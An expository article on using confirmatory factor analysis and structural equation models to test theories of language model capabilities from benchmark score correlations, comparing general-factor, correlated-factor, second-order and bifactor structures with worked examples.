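# Confirmatory factor analysis and structural equation models of language model benchmark scores

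## How benchmark scores can test a theory of capabilities

Confirmatory factor analysis is a statistical method for checking a theory about unobserved causes against the correlations between observed scores. Psychologists use it on mental tests because they cannot observe abilities such as reasoning directly and must infer them from how scores on different tests rise and fall together across many people. Since 2023, researchers have applied the same family of methods to large language models (LLMs), with LLMs in place of people and benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks with a scoring rule, in place of mental tests.

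The aim is to find out what benchmark scores measure. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2025) notes that AI researchers mostly treat a score and a capability as the same thing, so an LLM that scores high on mathematics problems is assumed to have general mathematical ability. That assumption can be wrong, because the questions may have been in the LLM's training data, the answer key may contain errors, and merely changing the names in an arithmetic problem can change the result. Theories also differ on whether LLMs have one general ability, several related abilities, or a general ability alongside narrower ones. Each theory implies a different pattern of correlations between scores, so researchers can test the theories against benchmark data.

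### The table of scores and the correlation matrix

The analysis starts with a table that has one row for each LLM and one column for each indicator. An indicator is any observed score used in the analysis, either for a single item (one question or task, usually scored right or wrong) or the total for a whole benchmark. In *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, Krakauer (2026) assembled such a table, with percentage scores for 39 LLMs from 2019 to 2025 on 14 benchmarks. More than half of its cells are empty, because developers stop running old benchmarks on new LLMs and rarely run new benchmarks on old ones.

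The correlation between any two columns is a number between −1 and 1 that expresses how closely the LLMs' standing on one indicator follows their standing on the other. It doesn't depend on the average level of the scores, so if every LLM scored exactly 40 points lower on a hard benchmark than on an easy one, the two would still correlate perfectly. The scores do need to vary, however. If all the LLMs in a sample score close to 100% on a benchmark, there are almost no differences to compare.

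The correlation matrix is a square table of the correlations between all pairs of columns. It has ones on its diagonal, and each correlation appears twice, once on either side. With p indicators, it holds p(p − 1)/2 distinct correlations. Eight benchmarks in Krakauer's data had enough overlap, which gives 28 correlations, all of them positive. They ranged from 0.42, between a test of commonsense pronoun puzzles (WinoGrande) and a set of competition mathematics problems (MATH), to 0.96, with a mean of 0.82. Krakauer accepted any pair of benchmarks that at least five LLMs had in common, so some of these values rest on very few LLMs, but the overall pattern recurs in larger samples.

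Psychologists call such an all-positive matrix a positive manifold. Correlations between benchmark scores don't have to be positive. If developers could improve programming only at the expense of general knowledge, scores in those two areas would correlate negatively. The pattern therefore needs an explanation, and a common ability is the obvious candidate.

### Spearman's schoolchildren

The British psychologist Charles Spearman found the same pattern in people. In *"General Intelligence," Objectively Determined and Measured*, Spearman (1904) tested how finely 24 children at a village school could tell apart tones, lights and weights, and compared the results with three rankings of the children's intelligence. All nine correlations were positive, with a mean of 0.38. At a preparatory school, Spearman compared marks in Classics, French, English and mathematics with musical talent and the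 ability to tell two pitches apart. These correlations were also all positive. Pitch discrimination correlated most strongly with Classics (0.66), followed by French (0.65), English (0.54) and mathematics (0.45), and the four subjects fell in the same order when Spearman ranked them by their correlations with one another.

Spearman concluded that all these activities draw, in different degrees, on one "common fundamental Function". But his data already contained an exception, because two Latin exercises and two French exercises each had something in common that the other pair lacked. Spearman estimated that what the Latin pair shared correlated only 0.86 with what the French pair shared. Later theories of intelligence differ mainly in how they treat overlap between tests that the common function doesn't explain, and so do the theories of LLM capabilities.

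### One factor, worked through

A factor is an unobserved variable that an analyst introduces to explain why indicators correlate. Take three benchmarks and put their scores on a standard scale, with mean 0 and variance 1. Suppose that one factor, η, also with variance 1, lies behind all three:

y₁ = 0.9η + ε₁
y₂ = 0.8η + ε₂
y₃ = 0.7η + ε₃

The numbers 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7 are loadings. A loading measures how strongly an indicator depends on a factor, and in this simple case it equals the correlation between the two. The ε terms are residuals, the part of each score that the factor does not explain. A residual includes noise and effects specific to one benchmark, such as an unusual answer format.

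The analyst assumes that the residuals are uncorrelated with the factor and with one another. Benchmarks 1 and 2 can then correlate only through η, so their correlation must equal the product of their loadings, 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72. Likewise, the correlation must be 0.9 × 0.7 = 0.63 for benchmarks 1 and 3, and 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56 for benchmarks 2 and 3.

| | Benchmark 1 | Benchmark 2 | Benchmark 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
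| Benchmark 1 | 1.00 | 0.72 | 0.63 |
| Benchmark 2 | 0.72 | 1.00 | 0.56 |
| Benchmark 3 | 0.63 | 0.56 | 1.00 |

The share of each benchmark's variance explained by the factor is its squared loading, which gives 81%, 64% and 49%. The residuals account for the remaining 19%, 36% and 51%. The product rule also implies Spearman's regular order, because an indicator with a higher loading correlates more strongly with every other indicator.

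The assumption about the residuals is called local independence, and it means that indicators are unrelated once the factors are held fixed. Among LLMs with the same value of η, an LLM's score on benchmark 1 would not help predict its score on benchmark 2. Local independence fails when two indicators share something outside the factors, for instance when two items reuse the same passage of text. An analyst can then add a covariance between their residuals. Petersen writes in an online textbook that this covariance represents a shared cause that the model omits.

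Three benchmarks are too few to test the one-factor theory, because their three correlations can be solved for the three loadings (one loading, for example, is the square root of 0.72 × 0.63 / 0.56, which is 0.9). A fourth benchmark makes the theory testable, because four loadings then have to reproduce six correlations. If the fourth benchmark's loading were 0.6, it would have to correlate 0.54, 0.48 and 0.42 with the other three. Correlations of 0.54, 0.48 and 0.70 would count against the theory, since no four loadings reproduce all six correlations.

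Even a perfect fit would not establish what the factor is. Krakauer separates the statistical regularity, which hardly anyone disputes, from the claim that a single capacity causes it. Godfrey Thomson argued in 1916 that tests correlate when they draw on overlapping samples of many small processes. In the more recent theory of mutualism, they correlate because abilities strengthen one another as they develop. For LLMs, other possible causes include shared training text and the tendency of later models to be better at everything.

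### The general equations

Real analyses have more indicators and often more factors, so analysts write the same idea with matrices. For one LLM:

y = ν + Λη + ε

and for the whole set of indicators:

Σ = ΛΨΛ′ + Θ

With p indicators and m factors, the symbols have these meanings:

- y is the list of the LLM's p observed scores.
- ν (nu) is a list of p intercepts, the scores to expect from an LLM whose factor values are all zero.
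- Λ (capital lambda) is the table of loadings, with a row for each indicator and a column for each factor. Λ′ is the same table with rows and columns swapped.
- η (eta) is the list of the LLM's values on the m factors.
- ε (epsilon) is the list of p residuals.
- Σ (capital sigma) is the implied covariance matrix: the variances and covariances that the indicators would have if the model were true. With standardised scores these are correlations.
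- Ψ (capital psi) holds the variances of the factors and their covariances with one another.
- Θ (capital theta) holds the variances of the residuals. Local independence makes every entry off its diagonal zero.

The equation for Σ follows from the one for y. The intercepts are constants, so they drop out of every covariance. The factors are uncorrelated with the residuals, so their contributions add. In the example above, Λ is the column 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and Ψ is 1. ΛΨΛ′ then has 0.72, 0.63 and 0.56 off the diagonal and 0.81, 0.64 and 0.49 on it. Adding the residual variances in Θ brings each diagonal entry to 1.

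Teaching material from UCLA's research computing office (OARC) describes the equation for y as a regression with an unobserved predictor. Because the predictor is unobserved, the analyst can't compare predictions with outcomes case by case, as in an ordinary regression, and has to rely on the covariances for evidence. The analyst picks the loadings and variances that bring Σ as close as possible to the covariance matrix computed from the data, then examines the remaining discrepancy. *AI Cartography* (Hardy, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) applies the same equations to single benchmark items. Because each answer is either right or wrong, the paper uses the equation for y to model an unobserved continuous response, and the answer is correct when that response crosses a threshold.

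### Three methods that look alike

Principal component analysis, exploratory factor analysis and confirmatory factor analysis all start from the same correlation matrix but serve different purposes. Writers on LLMs sometimes cite their results interchangeably.

Principal component analysis summarises the observed scores by finding their weighted sum with the largest possible variance, then the next largest among sums uncorrelated with it, and so on. In data from five benchmarks and the 19 LLMs with complete scores, Krakauer found that the first component explained 90% of the variance, compared with the 40–60% typical of human test batteries. *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks* (2026) reports that the first component explained almost 70% of the variance in a large set of LLM responses, and that up to three components were larger than random data would produce.

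Such figures are weak evidence for a general ability. When all the correlations are positive, the first component always gives every benchmark a positive weight, so it only restates the positive manifold. Principal component analysis also has no error term. Kearns shows that it amounts to the factor equation with the residuals set to zero, which forces the effects of each benchmark's wording and format into the components. In the three-benchmark example, the factor explains 65% of the total variance, but the first principal component of the same matrix explains 76%. The component's correlations with the benchmarks are 0.90, 0.88 and 0.83, while the true loadings are 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7, so the overstatement is largest for the weakest indicator.

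Exploratory factor analysis keeps the residuals. The analyst chooses the number of factors, usually with the help of a statistical rule, and leaves every loading free, so that any indicator may depend on any factor. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) applied it to 156 LLMs and ten benchmarks and found a single factor that explained 75% of the variance, with every loading above 0.76. When there are two or more factors, the analyst can replace them with mixtures of the same factors, an operation called rotation, without changing any implied correlation. All rotations therefore fit the data equally well, so analysts adopt the one that gives the simplest pattern of loadings and only then name the factors, based on which indicators load on them.

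Confirmatory factor analysis starts with a theory of which factors each benchmark depends on. Suppose the theory assigns three benchmarks to a mathematics factor and three others to a reading factor. The table Λ then has twelve cells, and the analyst fixes six of them at zero before estimating the rest, because under the theory each benchmark depends on only one of the two factors. If one of the mathematics benchmarks consists of long stories and also depends on reading, it will tend to correlate with the reading benchmarks more strongly than the model allows, which worsens the model's fit. An exploratory analysis of the same data would instead give that benchmark a loading on both factors. Exploratory models can fit badly too, but a bad fit then means only that there are too few factors or that some general assumption has failed. The confirmatory approach became practical after the statistician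 Karl Jöreskog published an estimation method in 1969.

A structural equation model goes a step further. As Petersen explains, confirmatory factor analysis supplies the measurement part, which ties indicators to factors, and the structural part adds regressions among the factors. The regressions can also bring in outside variables. For LLMs the natural one is size, the number of adjustable parameters, normally on a logarithmic scale:

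η = γx + ζ

Here x is the logarithm of size, γ (gamma) is its effect on the factor, and ζ (zeta) is the part of the ability that size does not predict. This addition can also be tested. If size affects the three benchmarks above only through the factor, and γ is 0.5 with x standardized, then the correlations between size and the benchmarks must be 0.45, 0.40 and 0.35, which is each loading times 0.5. These correlations do not test the direction of the arrow, which the analyst assumes. Kearns, who fits models of this type, warns that they do not permit causal inference.

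### Construct validity

Fitting a factor produces a set of numbers, and calling that factor "reasoning" is a further claim. *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (Cronbach and Meehl, 1955) set the standards for such claims. It defines a construct as "some postulated attribute of people, assumed to be reflected in test performance". Construct validity is the degree to which the evidence supports interpreting a score as a measure of that attribute. It has to be investigated whenever no single outcome could settle what a test measures. For example, no single observation defines anxiety, so a test of anxiety has to be judged by a pattern of results. Its scores should correlate with other people's ratings of tenseness and with existing anxiety scales, and hardly at all with social class or vocational aims.

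Campbell and Fiske (1959) named the two halves of this pattern in *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*. Convergent evidence is a high correlation between different measures of the same construct. Discriminant evidence is a lower correlation between measures of different constructs, and without it a test can be invalid even if its parts agree. They cite a test of social intelligence from the 1930s. Three of its subtests correlated 0.30, 0.23 and 0.31 with one another, but 0.31, 0.48 and 0.47 with ordinary mental-ability subtests that used a similar kind of task, so there was no evidence of a separate social intelligence. Campbell and Fiske also pointed out that every test combines a trait with a method of measuring it, so two tests may agree only because they share a method, such as multiple-choice questions.

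The same reasoning applies to LLMs. Freiesleben and Zezulka (2026) argue in *The Benchmarking Epistemology* that benchmarks are measuring instruments like psychological tests, and that validity is a property of the inferences people draw from scores, which always require assumptions beyond the scores. Kearns gives the example of MATH and FrontierMath, a much harder set of mathematics problems. If both measure mathematical ability, LLMs that do well on one should do well on the other, and the two should correlate more with each other than either does with a quiz on geography or history. Otherwise there is no reason to attribute the scores to mathematical ability rather than a general ability to do well on benchmarks. In a factor model, convergent evidence consists of substantial loadings on the intended factor, and discriminant evidence consists of factors that do not correlate almost perfectly.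 LLM benchmarks provide plenty of convergent evidence, with average correlations as high as Krakauer's 0.82, but discriminant evidence is much harder to find.

### The first factor study of LLMs

Burnell, Hao and colleagues (2023) were the first to apply factor analysis to LLMs, in *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities*. They used scores for 29 LLMs on 27 tasks from HELM, a public collection of benchmark results. The LLMs dated from 2020 to early 2023 and had between 0.4 and 530 billion parameters. Correlations between tasks were mostly positive, with a mean of 0.56. They ran an exploratory analysis because they had no prior theory of how LLM abilities are organised, and a rule that balances fit against simplicity indicated three factors.

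They named the factors comprehension, language modelling and reasoning. Summarising news articles and answering questions about a passage loaded on comprehension. Predicting the next word of ordinary text loaded on language modelling, and mathematics and abstract pattern puzzles loaded on reasoning. The three factors accounted for 82% of the variance. Comprehension correlated 0.51 with reasoning and 0.43 with language modelling. The correlation between reasoning and language modelling was 0.22 and could have been zero. Larger LLMs scored higher on all three factors. Instruction-tuned LLMs, which had extra training to follow users' requests, scored higher on reasoning and lower on language modelling. Burnell and colleagues concluded that LLM capabilities are "not monolithic".

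The evidence for that conclusion was weak. The model fitted poorly on the usual fit indices, which summarise how far the implied correlations lie from the observed ones. One of these indices, the CFI, was 0.70, and the conventional minimum is 0.90. Burnell and colleagues attributed the poor fit to the small sample, and a second analysis with Bayesian methods, which work better with few cases, gave much the same three groups of tasks. But both analyses estimated 351 correlations from the same 29 LLMs, and the factor scores in the paper show how much the results depended on a few of those LLMs. Two closely related LLMs from OpenAI, text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003, score more than three standard deviations above the mean on reasoning, and no other LLM reaches 1.1. Those two account for over three quarters of the variation on that factor. The factor may reflect a general difference between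 reasoning and comprehension, or mostly what distinguished one product line in 2022.

Larger samples soon became available from the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public site where the company Hugging Face ran the same benchmarks on thousands of freely downloadable LLMs. In 2024, Ilić and Gignac ran a confirmatory analysis on 591 of these models. Kearns analysed 4,395, and Hardy and colleagues analysed more than 4,000.

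## The competing structures and the constraints each imposes

Researchers must write rival theories as equations before they can start a confirmatory analysis. Hardy and colleagues wrote six such models for benchmark data. The models differ in the number of factors, which indicators depend on each factor, and which factors correlate.

Suppose researchers give many LLMs twelve tests, three each of mathematics, knowledge, code and instruction following (whether an LLM obeys explicit demands, such as a word limit). The twelve scores have 12 variances and 66 covariances, or 78 observed numbers. A structure has to reproduce these numbers from fewer free parameters, which the analyst estimates from the data instead of fixing in advance. The degrees of freedom are the number of observed numbers minus the number of free parameters, and they count the constraints that the data could contradict.

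In all the structures, scores are standardised (so the intercepts are zero), every factor has variance 1, and Θ is a diagonal matrix of the 12 residual variances.

### The six structures

A group factor is a factor on which only one set of indicators loads, here the three tests of one subject. With independent group factors, the score on test j in group k is

yⱼ = λⱼfₖ + εⱼ

where fₖ is the LLM's value on that group's factor. Λ has twelve rows and four columns, and each row contains one free loading and three zeros. Ψ has ones on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. The claim is that the four abilities of LLMs have nothing to do with one another, which Hardy and colleagues call the naive assumption of many leaderboards. There are 12 loadings and 12 residual variances, so 54 degrees of freedom remain, and all 54 constraints are of one kind. Within each group, three loadings can reproduce three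 correlations exactly. The 54 correlations between tests from different groups, however, must all be zero. The positive manifold contradicts that directly, so the structure serves mainly as a baseline.

The opposite theory has one general factor, g, on which every test loads:

yⱼ = λⱼg + εⱼ

Λ is now a single column without zeros, and Ψ is the number 1. According to this theory, LLMs have one ability and all twelve tests measure it. The model also has 24 parameters and 54 degrees of freedom, but its constraints are different, because each of the 66 correlations has to equal the product of two of the 12 loadings. Two mathematics tests can't correlate more strongly than their loadings on g allow, however similar their questions are.

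The correlated-factor model has the same equation and zeros in Λ as the independent-group-factor model, but it frees the six correlations in Ψ. Under this model, LLMs have four distinct abilities that tend to be positively correlated. The six extra parameters bring the total to 30 and leave 48 degrees of freedom. The model doesn't explain why the abilities are correlated.

A second-order model supplies one. It adds an equation for the group factors:

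yⱼ = λⱼfₖ + εⱼ
fₖ = γₖg + δₖ

Here γₖ is the loading of a group factor on g, and δₖ (delta) is the part of the group ability that g does not explain. Λ has the same zeros as before, and the tests do not load directly on g, so general ability affects test scores only through the four group abilities. The δ terms are uncorrelated with g and with one another, so each correlation in Ψ must equal the product of two γ's. Four γ's replace the six free correlations, which gives the model 28 parameters and 50 degrees of freedom.

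In a bifactor model, which Holzinger and Swineford introduced in 1937, the general factor acts on the tests directly:

yⱼ = aⱼg + bⱼsₖ + εⱼ

Each test has a general loading a and a group loading b. The column of Λ for g is full, and the other four columns have the same pattern of zeros as before. All ten correlations among the five factors are zero. Under this structure, a general ability affects every test, and each subject also has its own ability, unrelated to the general one and to the other three. Hardy and colleagues doubted that human abilities are uncorrelated in this way, but saw no reason to rule it out for LLMs before testing it.

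With 24 loadings and 12 residual variances, the bifactor model has 42 degrees of freedom. In this example, all 42 come from the correlations between tests in different groups, because 12 general loadings have to reproduce 54 such correlations. Within a group, the three group loadings can normally account for whatever the general factor leaves unexplained. With four or more tests per group, the model would also constrain the correlations within each group.

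The mathematics factor is mathematical ability as a whole in the correlated-factor model, but in the bifactor model it is only what the mathematics tests share beyond the general factor, g. An LLM that is excellent at everything could therefore have an average value on the bifactor version. Dunn and McCray (2020), in *The Place of the Bifactor Model in Confirmatory Factor Analysis*, warn that people easily misread these factors. The choice of model also affects any study of causes. Yang, Spirtes and colleagues (2017), in *Finding Pure Sub-Models for Improved Differentiation of Bi-Factor and Second-Order Models*, treat the bifactor and second-order structures as rival causal theories and point out that holding the general factor constant can greatly change how a group factor relates to other variables. For example, the size of an LLM could predict mathematical ability well but have no relation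 to the mathematics factor of a bifactor model.

The correlated bifactor model has the same equation and Λ, but frees the six correlations among the group factors. The four correlations between g and the group factors stay at zero. Under this model, the specialised abilities remain related to one another even among LLMs of equal general ability. Hardy and colleagues suggest that these leftover correlations could come from shared methods. The model has 42 parameters and 36 degrees of freedom, though this count can be misleading, as explained below.

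| Structure | Factors | Correlations among factors | Free parameters | Degrees of freedom |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent group factors | 4 | all zero | 24 | 54 |
| One general factor | 1 | none | 24 | 54 |
| Correlated factors | 4 | 6 free | 30 | 48 |
| Second-order | 5 | products of 4 loadings | 28 | 50 |
| Bifactor | 5 | all zero | 36 | 42 |
| Correlated bifactor | 5 | 6 free, 4 zero | 42 | 36 |

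### Nesting

One structure is nested in a larger one if restricting the larger one's parameters produces it. The larger structure always fits at least as well, and the analyst can test whether the restrictions worsen the fit more than chance would explain. Setting every factor correlation to 1 turns the correlated-factor model into the one-factor model, and setting them all to 0 gives independent group factors. A bifactor model becomes the one-factor model when all the group loadings are zero, and independent group factors when all the general loadings are zero.

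The second-order model is a special case of the correlated-factor model because it requires the factor correlations to be products. With four groups, writing M, K, C and I for mathematics, knowledge, code and instruction following, the requirement is

ψ(M,C) × ψ(K,I) = ψ(M,K) × ψ(C,I) = ψ(M,I) × ψ(K,C)

since each of the three expressions equals the product of all four γ's. These two equations are the two degrees of freedom that separate the models. Suppose that mathematics and code correlate 0.9 and all other pairs correlate 0.5. The leftmost product is then 0.45 and the others are 0.25, so no single general factor can account for the correlations. Mathematics and code would share something that the other abilities lack.

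Two constraints provide little basis for choosing between a second-order model and correlated factors. Dunn and McCray's review of language testing gives the example of the TOEFL iBT, an English exam with reading, listening, speaking and writing sections. Some studies favoured a second-order model, and others favoured four correlated factors. But the number of constraints grows quickly with the number of groups. The Open LLM Leaderboard has six benchmarks, so six second-order loadings have to reproduce 15 correlations, which leaves nine constraints.

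### The Schmid–Leiman conversion

It is less obvious that the second-order model is also a special case of the bifactor model. Schmid and Leiman published the conversion between them in 1957. Substituting the equation for fₖ into the equation for the test gives

yⱼ = λⱼγₖg + λⱼδₖ + εⱼ

The group factor has variance 1 and g explains γₖ² of it, so δₖ has variance 1 − γₖ². Dividing δₖ by its standard deviation produces a factor sₖ with variance 1, and the equation becomes

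yⱼ = (λⱼγₖ)g + (λⱼ√(1 − γₖ²))sₖ + εⱼ

This is a bifactor equation with general loading aⱼ = λⱼγₖ and group loading bⱼ = λⱼ√(1 − γₖ²). The ratio of the two is

aⱼ/bⱼ = γₖ/√(1 − γₖ²)

The test's loading λⱼ cancels out, so the ratio must be the same for every test in a group. Psychometricians call this the proportionality constraint. In each group of three tests, two of the ratios must equal the third. This gives two constraints per group and eight in all, which accounts for the difference between 50 and 42 degrees of freedom.

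The constraint is a strong assumption about tests. Suppose one mathematics test consists of bare equations and another of long word problems. The word problems may well depend more on general ability, relative to specifically mathematical skill, than the equations do. A second-order model allows one test to measure mathematical ability better than the other, but it requires the same mix of general and specific ability in both, because g affects each test only through mathematical ability. *The Bifactor Model Fits Better Than the Higher-Order Model*, which compares the two structures on human test batteries, cites the psychologist Gilles Gignac's view that the assumption is probably untenable.

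Yung, Thissen and McLeod (1999) proved in *On the Relationship between the Higher-Order Factor Model and the Hierarchical Factor Model* that any bifactor model is equivalent to a second-order model with added direct paths from the general factor to the indicators. Removing those paths gives the ordinary second-order model. The bifactor model therefore lacks the second-order model's constraint that general ability affects scores only through the group abilities.

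*The CALIS Procedure*, a manual for SAS's statistics software, includes a worked example that uses nine cognitive tests from the psychologist L. L. Thurstone. The tests form three groups of three, and the sample size is 213. The table below shows the reasoning group. The second-order columns give the manual's estimates after conversion. The bifactor columns give its estimates without the proportionality constraint, with the signs of the group loadings reversed (the direction of a factor is arbitrary).

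| Test | General, second-order | Group, second-order | General, bifactor | Group, bifactor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Letter series | 0.64 | 0.45 | 0.57 | 0.73 |
| Pedigrees | 0.59 | 0.42 | 0.66 | 0.25 |
| Letter grouping | 0.57 | 0.41 | 0.53 | 0.41 |

In the second-order columns, the general loading is 1.4 times the group loading for all three tests. Without the constraint, the ratio is 0.8 for letter series and 2.7 for pedigrees. The evidence that this difference is real is weaker than the table suggests. If the six proportionality constraints across all nine tests were true, they would worsen the fit by at least this much about 3 times in 100. According to SAS, this result rejects the second-order model at the 5% level but not at the 1% level.

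Proportionality also shows up directly in the correlations. Let tests 1, 2 and 3 be mathematics tests and test 4 a code test. In a second-order model,

r₁₃ × r₂₄ = r₂₃ × r₁₄

because both sides contain the same loadings. In a bifactor model, the equality generally holds only if tests 1 and 2 have the same ratio of general to group loading. Equations of this form, which compare two products of two correlations, have the name tetrad constraints. *When and why the second-order and bifactor models are distinguishable* (2017) shows that data can separate the two structures only to the degree that they violate the tetrad constraints peculiar to the second-order model.

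The correlated-factor model implies the same equality for tests 1 to 4, so it can't reproduce a bifactor model with unequal ratios. The bifactor model can't reproduce the case in which mathematics and code correlate 0.9 and the other pairs 0.5, because its tests from different groups correlate only through g. Neither model is nested in the other, so a test for nested models cannot decide between them. They overlap in the second-order model, which is the correlated-factor model with two added constraints, or the bifactor model with eight.

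Exploratory studies also often use the conversion to obtain bifactor results. *Direct Schmid–Leiman Transformations and Rank-Deficient Loadings Matrices* describes the usual procedure, in which the analyst extracts correlated factors from the scores, extracts a general factor from the correlations among those factors, and converts the result. Hundreds of studies have used this procedure. It forces the loadings to be proportional, so they are not evidence that proportionality holds.

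### When there are only three groups

With exactly three group factors, the second-order model places no equations on the factor correlations. Three correlations determine three second-order loadings. Without the instruction-following tests in the running example, for instance,

γ(M) = √(ψ(M,K) × ψ(M,C) / ψ(K,C))

and the other two loadings follow in the same way. The second-order and correlated-factor models then have the same implied covariance matrix, the same degrees of freedom and the same fit. *Development of a shyness scale for Chinese high school students* reports both for a questionnaire with three factors. The chi-square statistic, a measure of the discrepancy between implied and observed covariances, is 369.357 with 132 degrees of freedom in both rows of its results.

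Data can't show whether three correlated abilities have a common cause. Burnell and colleagues found three factors in LLM scores. Comprehension correlated 0.51 with reasoning and 0.43 with language modelling, and reasoning correlated 0.22 with language modelling. If a general factor is assumed to explain these correlations, its loadings are 1.00 for comprehension, 0.51 for reasoning and 0.43 for language modelling, which makes it practically the same thing as comprehension. The correlations are equally compatible with there being no general ability.

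The equivalence has one exception, which occurs when the formula gives a loading above 1 and the variance of δ would have to be negative. For example, factor correlations of 0.8, 0.8 and 0.5 are possible, but they give a loading of 1.13. A second-order model with no negative variances would fit such data worse.

Researchers sometimes add a restriction to distinguish models that would otherwise fit equally well. *Looking beyond seeing*, an analysis of human visual-spatial ability, set the unexplained variances of two of its three group factors equal and gained one degree of freedom. The test did not reject the restriction (p = 0.22). This result supports only the equality of the two variances and does not show whether a general ability underlies the three factors.

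Two groups provide even less information, because one correlation has to determine two second-order loadings. *Validation of the German Version of the Creative Imagination Scale (CIS)* solved this problem by setting the unexplained variance of one factor, imagery, to zero. That makes the general factor identical to imagery, so the other factor's loading on it equals the correlation between the two factors, 0.80.

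### Identification

A model is identified if no two different sets of parameter values produce the same implied covariance matrix. Otherwise, different sets of estimates can fit the data equally well, however many LLMs are in the sample.

The simplest problem is the unit of measurement. Doubling a factor's standard deviation and halving its loadings leaves every covariance unchanged, so the analyst has to fix the unit, usually by setting the factor's variance or one of its loadings to 1. In a second-order model, SAS gives the group factors variance 1 by setting the variance of each δ to 1 − γ². Reversing the sign of all the loadings on a factor makes no difference either, so the analyst also needs a sign convention, such as requiring the first loading to be positive.

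A group factor that correlates with no other factor also needs at least three indicators, because two would supply only one correlation for estimating two loadings. If it correlates with another group factor, two can be enough, since the correlations with that factor's indicators supply the missing information.

*Identifiability of Bifactor Models* (Fang, Guo and colleagues, 2021) gives the exact conditions under which a bifactor model is identified. Every group needs at least three tests with nonzero group loadings, and at least three groups must contain a test that loads on the general factor. The running example satisfies both conditions as long as none of these loadings is zero. The same conditions apply to right-or-wrong items in the threshold version of the model, if the residuals are normally distributed.

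A bifactor model with two groups can be identified only if at least one group has four or more tests. Two groups of three are not enough, even though they supply 21 variances and covariances for 18 parameters. The correlations between the groups depend only on products of general loadings, one from each group, so doubling the general loadings in one group and halving them in the other leaves those correlations unchanged. The group loadings can then compensate for the change within each group. The six benchmark totals of the Open LLM Leaderboard therefore can't support a bifactor model in which every benchmark belongs to a group, unless the analyst adds further restrictions. Hardy and colleagues avoided the problem by analysing individual questions, so that each benchmark became a group with many indicators.

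In a bifactor model, the general factor must also be uncorrelated with the group factors. Fang and colleagues prove that the model is never identified without this restriction. Any amount of the general factor can be added to a group factor without changing the covariances, as long as the general loadings of that group's tests are reduced by a matching amount.

The group factors can be allowed to correlate, but identification then depends on the values of the loadings. If the tests in a group have loadings on g proportional to their loadings on sₖ, they depend on the two factors only through one fixed mixture, and their scores contain no information about its composition. Suppose that this is true of all four groups and that the four mixtures all correlate 0.64 with one another. In one solution, g explains 64% of each mixture and the group factors are uncorrelated. In another, g explains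 36% and the group factors correlate 0.44. In a third, g explains nothing and the group factors correlate 0.64. All three solutions imply the same covariance matrix and therefore fit equally well, although they range from a strong general ability to none.

A correlated bifactor model therefore needs groups in which the tests do not all have the same ratio. Fang and colleagues prove that at least two such groups are necessary, and that three are sufficient if every group has three or more tests. *Exact Exploratory Bi-factor Analysis* (2024) establishes identification for its own data under the stricter condition that no two tests in any group of three or more have the same ratio.

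Estimated loadings are never exactly proportional, so a fitted model will usually pass a formal check of identification. But only the departures from proportionality carry information about the split between g and the group factors. When the departures are small, very different splits fit almost equally well, and which one fits best depends on sampling error. If the second-order model is true, the population loadings are exactly proportional. Bee, Koch and Eid (2023), in *A General Theorem and Proof for the Identification of Composed CFA Models*, trace the problem to linear dependence among the columns of Λ, which the Schmid–Leiman conversion always creates. They cite earlier findings that unidentified models give misleading estimates that do not replicate in other samples, and sometimes give impossible estimates.

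## What correlated-factor and bifactor structures predict

Suppose that in the twelve-test example, the three tests in every group load 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7 on their group factor. Under both the correlated-factor and the second-order model, two tests of the same subject then correlate 0.72, 0.63 or 0.56, depending on the pair. The correlation between a mathematics test and a code test is the product of their two loadings and the correlation between the mathematics and code factors. The structures predict different correlations between groups, and different relationships between those correlations and the ones within a group. Two checks show these differences using only arithmetic on the correlation matrix.

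### Products of correlations across four groups

If g is the only link between the groups, the correlation between any two group factors is the product of their loadings on g. In this example, the loadings are 0.9 for mathematics, 0.8 for knowledge, 0.8 for code and 0.4 for instruction following. The table compares the resulting correlations with another set that a correlated-factor model also allows.

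| Pair of group factors | Linked only by g | Freely correlated |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics–knowledge | 0.72 | 0.70 |
| Mathematics–code | 0.72 | 0.80 |
| Mathematics–instruction following | 0.36 | 0.30 |
| Knowledge–code | 0.64 | 0.60 |
| Knowledge–instruction following | 0.32 | 0.40 |
| Code–instruction following | 0.32 | 0.30 |

The four groups can be divided into two pairs in three ways. If g is the only link between the groups, the product of the two within-pair correlations must be the same for all three divisions. In the middle column the products are 0.72 × 0.32, 0.72 × 0.32 and 0.36 × 0.64, all equal to 0.2304. In the right-hand column they are 0.70 × 0.30 = 0.21, 0.80 × 0.40 = 0.32 and 0.30 × 0.60 = 0.18. No single general factor can produce the right-hand correlations, although each is within 0.08 of the corresponding value in the middle column.

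The factors are unobserved, but the product check works just as well on the tests. If we use the test with the highest loading in each group, 0.9, every product of two correlations contains all four loadings once, so all three products are multiplied by 0.9⁴, or 0.656. In one case all three become 0.151, and in the other they become 0.138, 0.210 and 0.118. The check applies to all 81 ways of choosing one test from each group in the example.

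The bifactor and one-factor models also imply equal products, so unequal products count against every structure in which a general factor alone connects the groups. Equal products are weaker evidence for these structures, because a correlated-factor model also allows equal products but does not require them.

### Ratios inside and outside a group

Mathematics tests 1 and 2 have loadings of 0.9 and 0.8. Their correlations with mathematics test 3 are 0.63 and 0.56, a ratio of 1.125. If the mathematics and code factors correlate 0.72, the two tests' correlations with the best code test are 0.583 and 0.518, which is the same ratio. Both tests are related to every other test only through mathematical ability, so the ratio is always 0.9/0.8, however strongly mathematics and code correlate.

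A bifactor model drops this requirement. Suppose test 1, the bare equations from the earlier example, has a general loading of 0.6 and a group loading of 0.6. Test 2, the word problems, has general and group loadings of 0.8 and 0.2, and test 3 has loadings of 0.7 and 0.4, in the same order. The code test has a general loading of 0.7.

| | Equations | Word problems | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation with mathematics test 3 | 0.66 | 0.64 | 1.03 |
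| Correlation with the code test | 0.42 | 0.56 | 0.75 |

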